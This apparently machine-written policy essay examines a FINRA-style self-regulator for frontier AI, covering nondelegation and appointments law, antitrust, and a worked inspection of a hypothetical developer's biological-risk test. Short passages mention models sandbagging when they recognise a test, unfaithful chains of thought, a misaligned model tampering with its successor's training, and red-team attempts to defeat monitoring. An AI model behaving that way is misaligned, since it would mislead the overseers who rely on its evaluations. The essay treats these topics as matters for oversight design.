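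A supervisor for AI would need the power both to order the self-regulator to propose a rule and to write one itself, as Thomas proposes. For example, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the supervisor could have given the self-regulator 60 days to propose a rule on isolating agents during research, and written the rule itself if it failed to do so.

### Can rules keep up with models?

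OpenAI's top model was GPT-5.6 in June 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, a change roughly every ten weeks.

| Procedure | Time the government has to decide | OpenAI models in that time, at one every ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, minor change | None needed first; 60 days to suspend the rule | 0 to 1 |
| SEC, ordinary change | 45 to 90 days after publication | 0 to 1 |
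| SEC, contested change | 180 to 240 days after publication | 2 to 3 |
| Federal Trade Commission, horse-racing rules | 60 days after publication | 0 to 1 |
| FERC, electricity standards | No fixed deadline | Unknown |

These figures leave out drafting, which can take much longer than approval. A self-regulator that followed FINRA's slower route would often finish a rule about one model after developers had released two or three more.

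The obvious remedy is to put lasting duties in the rules and technical detail elsewhere. A rule could require developers to run the current version of a biological test before release. The self-regulator's staff could then update the test itself through a fast-track procedure, and the supervisor could suspend any update. This works only if the updates are technical. Making a test easier or raising the score that triggers safeguards changes the rule, even if the change is labelled a technical update.

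Hassabis's plan to keep the tests private would conflict with a procedure like section 19(b), which depends on publication and comment. An AI statute could require the body to publish the danger it tests for, the passing standard and the testing procedure. It could let officials with security clearances review the test questions in private.

### Why Britain does not approve the press code

The Press Recognition Panel checks a press regulator's code against the Charter's criteria but does not approve the wording. Impress did not need the Panel's permission to adopt its new code in 2023.

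This restraint protects free expression. A rule on accuracy or discrimination affects what newspapers can print about a minister, a war or immigration. An official who approved each rule could press for wording that made hostile coverage harder, and editors might soften their stories even without a formal order. England stopped licensing printed works in 1695, and British newspapers are deeply suspicious of anything that resembles licensing.

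Most AI safety rules don't carry the same danger, because approving a test of whether a model helps with chemical weapons gives a government little influence over political opinion. A light check like the Panel's would also leave the main gap in California's law open, because a self-regulator could pass the check with a rulebook that covered every mandatory subject but required very little of developers.

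The danger returns if the rules reach what models say about politics. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A supervisor with open-ended power to rewrite safety rules could try to impose a similar standard on every model on the market. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, written reasons and court review. The list should be short and concern catastrophic harm.

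### The constitutional objection

In the United States, the state's approval of a self-regulator's rules is also a constitutional requirement. The argument against a FINRA for AI runs as follows:

1. The Constitution gives the federal government's legislative, executive and judicial powers to Congress, the president and the courts.
2. A body that binds unwilling companies to its rules, investigates them and punishes them uses those powers.
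3. A private body may therefore do such things only as the subordinate of a public agency.
4. A FINRA for AI would not be subordinate enough.

The Supreme Court decided in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) that Congress can't simply hand regulation to an industry. A statute had let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal, together with a majority of miners, set maximum working hours for every mine, and let similar majorities set minimum wages in each district. The Court struck this down because it gave some companies power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A dozen AI developers writing binding rules for one another would be in much the same position as the coal producers.

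Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised system in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them. Under *Adkins*, an industry can draft rules if the government has final authority over them. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) stresses that the commission, not the producers, ultimately set the prices.

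The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculated how much telephone companies should pay into a fund for affordable service. The Court allowed this because the company did arithmetic, made no policy and followed the Federal Communications Commission's directions, and because its projections took effect only after the Commission had a chance to revise them. The ruling offers limited support for delegation in AI, because a body that decides how much help with a biological weapon is too much would be making policy.

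### Horse racing and the split over enforcement

The closest precedent for a new FINRA is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress recognised in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Congress modelled it on securities regulation, with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as supervisor, but at first did not give the FTC the power to change the Authority's rules. In a dispute over horseshoes, the FTC told objectors that it could not question the Authority's policy.

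In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this was unconstitutional. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. All three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have upheld it, as FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) explains. In those courts' territory, a private body can therefore draft binding rules, provided a federal agency can replace them.

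The courts disagree about enforcement. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down the Authority's powers to investigate, search, fine and sue in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The FTC can review a fine from scratch, but only after the Authority has completed every earlier step. In one case, the Authority's investigators served a woman at her home with notice of a doping charge. By her account, they also searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and barred her from racing for four years, and she settled before the FTC could rule.

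The court compared this to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and issue tickets. The mayor might later cancel a ticket, but most people would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the Authority was subordinate because it lacked the final say on rules and enforcement (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). In the court's view, the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control how the Authority investigates. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency can't use a rule to take over powers that Congress gave to someone else.

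The Department of Justice defends the Authority by arguing that if it watches a video of a race and penalises a jockey for striking a horse too often with a riding crop, the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so the Authority has in effect made a recommendation. This is a good answer to a challenge to the whole statute, because the challengers must show that no application of it would be valid.

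As with the video, an agency could check some AI enforcement decisions afterwards, for example by rerunning a test that a model had failed and comparing the scores. But an agency can't undo a search of a developer's confidential records. And if a private body delays a model's release until the developer's next model is ready, a later ruling can't restore three months of lost sales.

On 28 August the Department of Justice asked the Supreme Court to hear the government's and the Authority's appeals from the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold in the meantime, and the Authority continues to operate in most of the states concerned.

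### *Alpine* and the power to expel

FINRA faced its own test when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, through a fast-track proceeding. FINRA had concluded that Alpine was violating an earlier order against it. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC, but only after FINRA had put it out of business.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time to seek review had run out. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* explains that the court thought Alpine likely to win its private nondelegation claim. The judges agreed on this point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, and the majority left open whether FINRA's officials needed a government appointment (Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024)).

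The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) suggests that the justices may have agreed with the Justice Department that a dispute over a preliminary order was a poor case for deciding such a large question. Their refusal therefore doesn't amount to approval of FINRA.

In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of the eight claims brought by Alpine and another brokerage, and found that FINRA was a private entity (AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). The remaining claim was that firms facing FINRA penalties have a right to a jury. Howell held that the two brokerages would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court (Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). A month earlier the Sixth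 Circuit had decided *Smith v. SEC and FINRA*, which Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes as a procedural win for FINRA but a warning on the substance.

A body that can exclude an AI developer from the American market would have a power much like expulsion. The safest reading of *Alpine* is that a federal agency must review such a decision before it takes effect. This review could be too slow in an emergency, so the agency would need its own power to suspend a dangerous model immediately.

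FINRA's lawyers, quoted in InvestmentNews, also argue from history that self-regulation of securities has "traditionally been private, not governmental" for centuries. An AI body could not make this argument, because Congress would be creating its power from scratch.

### Who appoints and removes the regulators

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free enterprise and limited government, rejects the whole model. The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president to appoint important federal officials with the Senate's consent, though Congress may let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser officials. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA's staff enforce federal law, write regulations and conduct examinations without any such appointment. He concludes that the president's powers can't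 be transferred to a private body.

Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), is making the same case in court. In July it asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel penalties that FINRA had imposed on a broker, William Kielczewski, and the SEC had upheld. Frank-Holzner (2025) argues similarly in the *Minnesota Law Review* that people who make rules and judge cases under federal law exercise "significant authority", the Supreme Court's test for an officer of the United States.

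Morgan overstates the case against FINRA by treating its unconstitutionality as settled. Howell rejected the appointments argument, and the Fifth Circuit rejected it for the horse-racing Authority in the same decision that struck down the Authority's enforcement powers. Both rulings relied on the body being private. Under a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak, the passenger railway, a corporation counts as part of the government if the government creates it by special law for public purposes and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

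Giving the government more control over an AI regulator's board therefore makes it easier to show that the body is subordinate, but also strengthens the argument that its directors are federal officers. Congress would be safer recognising an existing nonprofit than founding one by statute and choosing its directors.

*Trump v. Slaughter* made this dilemma worse. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't protect the heads of agencies with executive power from dismissal by the president (Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*). The case concerned the FTC, but the ruling probably also covers other commissions that sue in federal court, issue binding regulations and judge claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. An AI supervisor would do all of these. Chief Justice John Roberts gave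 the Federal Reserve as an example of an office without executive power (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)), but an AI supervisor could hardly claim the same exception.

Thomas's plan would make the board more independent than FINRA's, because only the board could remove a director. That is the plan's best protection against political interference, but it also weakens his constitutional defence. When the Fifth Circuit explained why FINRA differed from the horse-racing Authority, it noted that the SEC can remove FINRA's directors for cause, while the FTC has no such power over the Authority's.

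Congress could meet Morgan's objection by copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. It is legally a nonprofit corporation, charges industry fees, and can pay more than the civil service. But the SEC appoints its members and, since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, can remove them at will. An AI version would keep the expert salaries Thomas wants but lose the independence, since a president who can dismiss the supervising agency's leaders could pressure the board through them.

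### Which plans would survive?

A new federal self-regulator would be safest if it had the features of FINRA that the Fifth Circuit found important and also followed *Alpine*. Thomas's July plan does most of this.

| Government control | FINRA | Horse-racing Authority | Thomas, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency must approve rules | Yes, but silence can count as approval | Yes | Yes |
| Agency can change rules | Yes | Yes, since 2022 | Yes, within the listed subjects |
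| Agency can enforce the rules itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agency acts before the heaviest sanctions take effect | Yes for expulsion, under *Alpine* | Only if it grants a stay | Yes, because it handles suspensions and large fines itself |
| Agency can remove directors | Yes, for cause | No | No |

Thomas could fix the problem in the last row by letting the supervisor remove a director for serious misconduct, but not for an unwelcome vote. He should also specify that a penalty the developer contests takes no effect until the supervisor has decided. With those changes, the plan would probably be upheld even in the Fifth Circuit, though not if the Washington Legal Foundation wins its appointments argument. The court deliberately expressed no opinion on whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

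Google's plan is too vague to judge. A regulator that checks whether developers have kept their own promises would raise few problems, but Google also wants a body with binding rules and does not say what the supervising agency could overrule. Hassabis's plan would be safe while testing is voluntary. Once models had to pass before release, the body would decide who could sell AI in the United States, so a federal official would have to make the final decision. Under the Bessent plan, as Bloomberg describes it, the body would report to the SEC, but it is unclear whether the SEC could rewrite the body's rules.

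The FRONTIER Act would be easier to defend against a legal challenge over delegation than any of these. Its private verifiers would inspect developers and report their findings, but the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether to suspend a model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans are also fairly safe from such a challenge because a government agency would exercise any coercive power the plans create.

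Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, accepts that the government lacks the knowledge and speed to test frontier models alone, and he calls this a serious argument for giving private experts substantial authority. But he considers the argument incomplete, because earlier attempts at audited self-regulation failed in recurring ways and ran into constitutional barriers that supporters may underestimate (paper abstract, in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

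The Cato Institute describes how government control over self-regulators grew in securities law. In the 1930s the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, wanted exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". By 1975 failures had led Congress to give the SEC much more power over self-regulators' rules and discipline. Cato concludes that adding government control to satisfy the Constitution also brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

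Its solution is to divide tasks by how coercive they are. Private bodies would develop tests and carry out routine audits. A federal agency would either make any decision that compels disclosure or blocks a release, or review it promptly before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for that review and decide whether a company could deploy a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

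Cato's division is sensible, and it resolves much of Cato's own complaint about delay. Most of a self-regulator's work would be testing and auditing, which could move quickly. Only a few decisions a year would need the slow procedure, and those are the ones on which a developer most deserves a hearing. The division would be harder to apply to inspections, because inspectors would find little if they had to ask an agency before demanding each document.

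### The antitrust problem without a statute

SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, would avoid the nondelegation problem because no law would force anyone to obey it. But without a statute, its founders have to worry about the Sherman Act, which bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against any harm to competition, so agreeing on a common method for testing biological risk should be fairly low-risk. An agreement that nobody will release a model for three months is much riskier, because competitors would be limiting what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected the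 public from unsafe buildings.

Standards bodies can also be liable for what their members do. In the 1970s a manufacturer's employees used their positions in the American Society of Mechanical Engineers to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society responsible in 1982. If engineers from SAFA's founders wrote a standard that an open-source competitor could not meet, and SAFA then told customers that the competitor's models were unsafe, the competitor might bring a similar claim.

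On 18 September 2026, before SAFA existed, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development.

The claim looks weak on its face, because executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and the law gives companies wide freedom to ask the government for regulation. But a contract among SAFA's members to delay releases would itself be the agreement that public statements alone do not prove.

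Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Both positions are reasonable because they suit different kinds of cooperation. Without a waiver, companies can exchange test methods and incident reports with careful legal advice, but they would be unwise to agree on release dates.

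In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is reasonable, because three leading companies with an exemption could falsely claim safety as a reason for holding back competitors. Guidance would reassure companies about what federal officials are likely to prosecute, but it would not stop a private antitrust lawsuit like the subscribers', in which a successful plaintiff can recover three times their losses.

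Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that real government supervision can help a self-regulator with antitrust law as well as with the Constitution. In 1963 the Court let a Texas dealer bring an antitrust claim after the exchange had made its members cut off his private telephone lines without explanation. The SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from an antitrust claim because the SEC did supervise commission rates. States face a similar rule. In 2015 the Court held that a North Carolina dental board run mainly by practising dentists had no antitrust immunity, because the state did not actively supervise it.

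Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the statute that creates the self-regulator. The exception should cover only rules the supervisor has approved, so that a private deal to delay a rival's model would remain illegal. In the interim, he suggests a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would also give companies a defence if they acted within a plan federal officials sponsored and monitored. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used that power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

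## How an inspector would check a safety framework

Legal powers achieve little unless someone finds out whether developers follow the rules. An inspector could check whether a developer did what its safety framework says, whether the framework is good enough, or whether the model is safe. Each check requires different evidence, and a developer can do well on one but badly on another.

| Question | Evidence needed | What a "yes" leaves open |
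|---|---|---|
| Did the developer do what its framework says? | Dated test records, minutes of meetings, interviews with staff | Whether the promises were worth much |
| Is the framework good enough? | The reasons for each threshold, other developers' frameworks, records of past incidents | Whether staff follow it |
| Is the model safe? | New tests of the model and its safeguards, records of how it behaves in use | Whether the next version will be safe too |

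These answers can differ in practice. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Compliance is the easiest of the three to audit, but a body that checked only compliance could certify a very weak framework. A company that promised only to "consider biological risks before release" would pass if its managers had held a meeting about them. Google's FARO would start with compliance audits. The version of SB 813 that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) analysed in July included an advanced standard, under which auditors would also have judged whether safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate to the system's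 purpose.

### An inspection, step by step

Suppose a developer called Alder sets its biological threshold at 65 percent on a 200-question test of laboratory problem-solving. If a model reaches that score, Alder must add strong safeguards before release. Alder also commits in its framework to have staff test the version they plan to release and a safety committee review the result. Alder reports that its new model got 116 questions right, or 58 percent, and releases it.

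The inspector first sets the scope by writing down the exact claim she is checking, the model versions it covers and the relevant dates. Alder would prefer her to look only at the released version, but she also includes the earlier versions that Alder's staff used and every draft of the framework from the past year.

The inspector can do this only if she chooses what to examine. At OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities, but only within one training run, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will at least publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

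The inspector then asks for the records of every run of the test. Otherwise, Alder could run it five times and show her only the lowest score. The records show a single run, but the model refused to answer 30 questions in it, and staff marked these as wrong. The model got 116 of the other 170 right, which is 68 percent.

METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how much an inspector can learn from records. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. The models had become too capable for the available tests, so Anthropic's claim about their abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion,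 and METR later expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Holding such records makes an inspector a target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Inspectors can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, as OpenAI's assessors do.

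Next, the inspector repeats the test on a version of the model that Alder has trained not to refuse. This version gets 134 questions right, or 67 percent, which is above the threshold. Developers have supplied such versions before. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside groups testing models for biological and cyber dangers with and without safeguards.

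But 200 questions are too few to settle the matter. The usual 95 percent margin of error on a test score is

*1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),*

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. For Alder's model this is 6.5 percentage points, so its true ability could correspond to any score from 60.5 to 73.5 percent. To get the margin down to two points, the inspector would need more than 2,100 questions. A sensible framework would therefore require safeguards whenever the margin of error includes the threshold.

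A score also doesn't measure how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that question-and-answer benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, the companies published too little for outsiders to tell what the results meant. An inspector who can see the full records avoids that problem. She can also ask biologists to try realistic tasks with the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, and judge how much it would help a novice.

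If Alder's claim had been about a cyber threshold, she could have watched the model try to break into a practice network. Success is easier to recognise there, though a practice network may be less well defended than a real one.

The inspector then interviews staff, and an engineer tells her that he warned his manager about the refusals before release. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". FINRA can require people who work for its members to testify, and can bar them from the industry if they refuse. An AI inspector would need a similar power, and staff who speak to her would need protection.

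She then examines the decision to deploy. The minutes show that Alder's safety committee met before the release and approved it. However, the committee saw only a one-page summary, which gave the 58 percent score and left out the refusals. Alder had already announced the launch date.

She answers each question separately in her report. Alder complied, because its staff tested the release version and its committee reviewed the result, which is all the framework required. An inspector who could check only compliance would therefore have had to certify Alder without reservations. But the framework is not good enough, because it treats a refusal as proof that the model lacks knowledge, and users often find ways around refusals. It remains uncertain whether the model is safe.

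Finally, she sets deadlines for Alder to change its method and repeat the test, and returns to check. OpenAI set a useful precedent with its open-weight model gpt-oss. After outside assessors reviewed its method for estimating the worst that a malicious user could do with the model, OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. Unlike those assessors, Alder's inspector could challenge the company's explanations.

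### Models that only staff use

Alder's staff had been using early versions of the model for ten weeks before anyone ran the biological test. This did not breach Alder's framework, which covered only release.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also cause harm inside the company, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it, and testing the model alone would not reveal gaps in those procedures.

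To check how a developer uses its models internally, an inspector needs to know when staff first used each version, what computers and data it could reach, and who received alerts when it misbehaved. She should also try to defeat the monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks doing this at OpenAI and found several new weaknesses, according to a summary METR published in October. METR had done similar work at Anthropic in March.

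Developers have shown that they can open this part of their business to outsiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before they answer). Meta took part even though it opposes a national regulator. But companies that joined this pilot can decline to join future ones.

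Publishing an inspector's findings is harder. Transluce may test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids it from publishing the results. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Developers have some legitimate reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, but a self-regulator should still receive the unredacted findings, so that a committee connected to the company is not the only body that can act on them.

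### Changing the framework before release

The drafts also show that Alder raised its biological threshold from 60 to 65 percent nine days before release. The model's reported score was 58 percent, with a margin of error that extended up to 64.8 percent. Alder could therefore say with some confidence that the model was below the new threshold, but not that it was below the old one.

Real developers have also changed their frameworks shortly before a release. Anthropic amended its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The amendment removed the requirement that ASL-3 security stop "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or could request it.

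Anthropic published the new version, and there is a reasonable case for the change, because it is extremely hard to stop a trusted engineer from stealing something she works with every day. But the company relaxed the standard shortly before it would have had to meet it. An auditor who checked only the version in force on release day would have missed this.

California's SB 53 offers weak protection against late changes to a safety framework. Its 30-day deadline for explaining changes would let a developer amend its framework, release a model the next day and give its reasons four weeks later. A self-regulator could instead hold each model to the framework in force when its training began. Developers could tighten their rules at any time but would need permission to loosen them for a model already in training. Some requests would be justified, for example if a test turned out to be faulty.

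### What outside evaluators can see and publish

No outside evaluator has the full powers of Alder's inspector, but several gained much better access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI's four agreements followed in November.

| Company and assessor | Scope | People and time | Limits on publication |
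|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Risks from its models and its safety practices | Six people | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether monitoring would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; restrictions on using what staff say |
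| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run; a later test of its monitoring | Not announced | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | As for METR, plus no results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not announced | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

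EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies METR's staff with equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the company cannot block publication. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

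OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

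The rule on interviews is the most restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so. Under this rule, Alder's engineer would have given the inspector a good lead but no evidence, and he might have kept quiet if he had needed his employer's approval to talk.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but has not kept Altman's promise, and he says Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down an approach from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. This suggests it is independent, but a regulator would hesitate to appoint an inspector that the inspected company had recently tried to buy.

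Still, the terms for assessors have improved within a year. In contract extracts it published in November 2025, OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. According to Apollo Research, OpenAI may now ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the pilot.

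Redaction still means the public must take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, which is much better than silence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

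Differences between the public and private versions of a document can matter. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, so the public statement was defensible, but only someone who read both versions could see how close the estimate was to 2.

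*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR shares a building with staff from AI companies, and some of its employees have close social ties to people at those companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

The last point is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot ask its government supervisor to leave. A self-regulator with a legal right of entry would solve this problem. It would do less to reduce the social ties, since it would recruit from the same small field. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic in its reviews more than once despite these ties, though they may have softened its judgement in ways outsiders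 cannot see.

### Levels of assurance

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) focuses on whether a company follows its own framework. It sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive options for who conducts the review, what information the reviewer sees and how much becomes public. These options help with designing the compliance part of an inspection, but even the comprehensive one would not by itself fix a weak framework.

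*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) covers a company's practices more widely, including whether they meet outside standards. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system at the lowest level to continuous verification at the highest, designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

Transluce's six-week pilot ranks near the bottom of this scale. METR's presence at Anthropic ranks higher because its staff can follow the work as it happens. Both are far from the top because they rely on the company to supply honest records. Most inspections would not need to assume deliberate deception, but an inspector should at least copy test records directly from the computers that produced them, which makes later editing much harder.

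A common way of reporting access would help readers compare reviews. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A self-regulator could require every inspection report to state what the inspector asked for, what she received, and how confident she is as a result.

### How often to inspect

FINRA examines every member at least once every four years and the riskiest firms every year. It has more than 3,000 members, so it must carry out at least 750 routine examinations a year. It also opens special examinations after a tip, a customer complaint or other signs of trouble. Examiners request records in advance, interview staff, discuss their findings with the firm and then send a written report, to which the firm must respond.

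Press regulators rely mainly on complaints, though IPSO also collects annual statements from its members about their standards and training. An AI regulator could not rely mainly on complaints, because outsiders rarely see a developer's mistakes.

Complaints from a developer's own staff would still be valuable. SB 53 bans retaliation against employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. A self-regulator could run its own channel and treat a credible report as grounds for an immediate inspection.

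With about a dozen developers, the regulator could examine every firm. Thomas expects enforcement to consist mainly of examinations, as in finance. If a self-regulator hired 200 engineers, it could assign 16 or 17 to each developer, nearly three times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. It would then decide by risk which events within a company to examine. Inspectors should come in when a company trains a new model, has a security breach, changes a threshold or sees a sudden jump in a test score, but a routine update to a small model could wait.

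### What testing cannot settle

Even an inspector with unlimited access can prove less about a model than an engineer can about a bridge. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability. But a model that fails the test may still have the ability, and a tester with a better method, better tools or more computing time might have brought it out.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. They might act more cautiously than usual or deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI has let some outside assessors read its models' chains of thought because this can expose behaviour that doesn't show in the final answers. This check is useful if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour, but an inspector cannot assume that it does. An inspector can also check records of ordinary use, which the model is less likely to treat as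 a test.

Experts can also disagree about the same evidence. METR writes that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Inspectors should report such disagreements instead of forcing them into a pass or a fail. But a release decision has only two outcomes, so the rulebook needs to state in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Requiring the safeguards would be the safer default and would also give developers a reason to pay for better tests.

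*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the state of the science. These doubts are a good reason for a self-regulator to be modest about what it certifies, but a weaker reason to delay inspections. The inspector found the most damaging facts in Alder's case through records and an interview, which required no new science.

### Help from government testers

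To judge whether 65 percent is the right threshold, a private inspector would want to know which steps in making a biological weapon usually stop people who try. Some of that information is secret and governments cannot share it widely, so she may not have it. CAISI, the US office that tests frontier models, could work with cleared specialists to run a classified test and tell the inspector only whether the model was above the threshold, below it or too close to call. It could do the same for cyberattacks, where intelligence agencies know more than most companies about how serious attackers operate.

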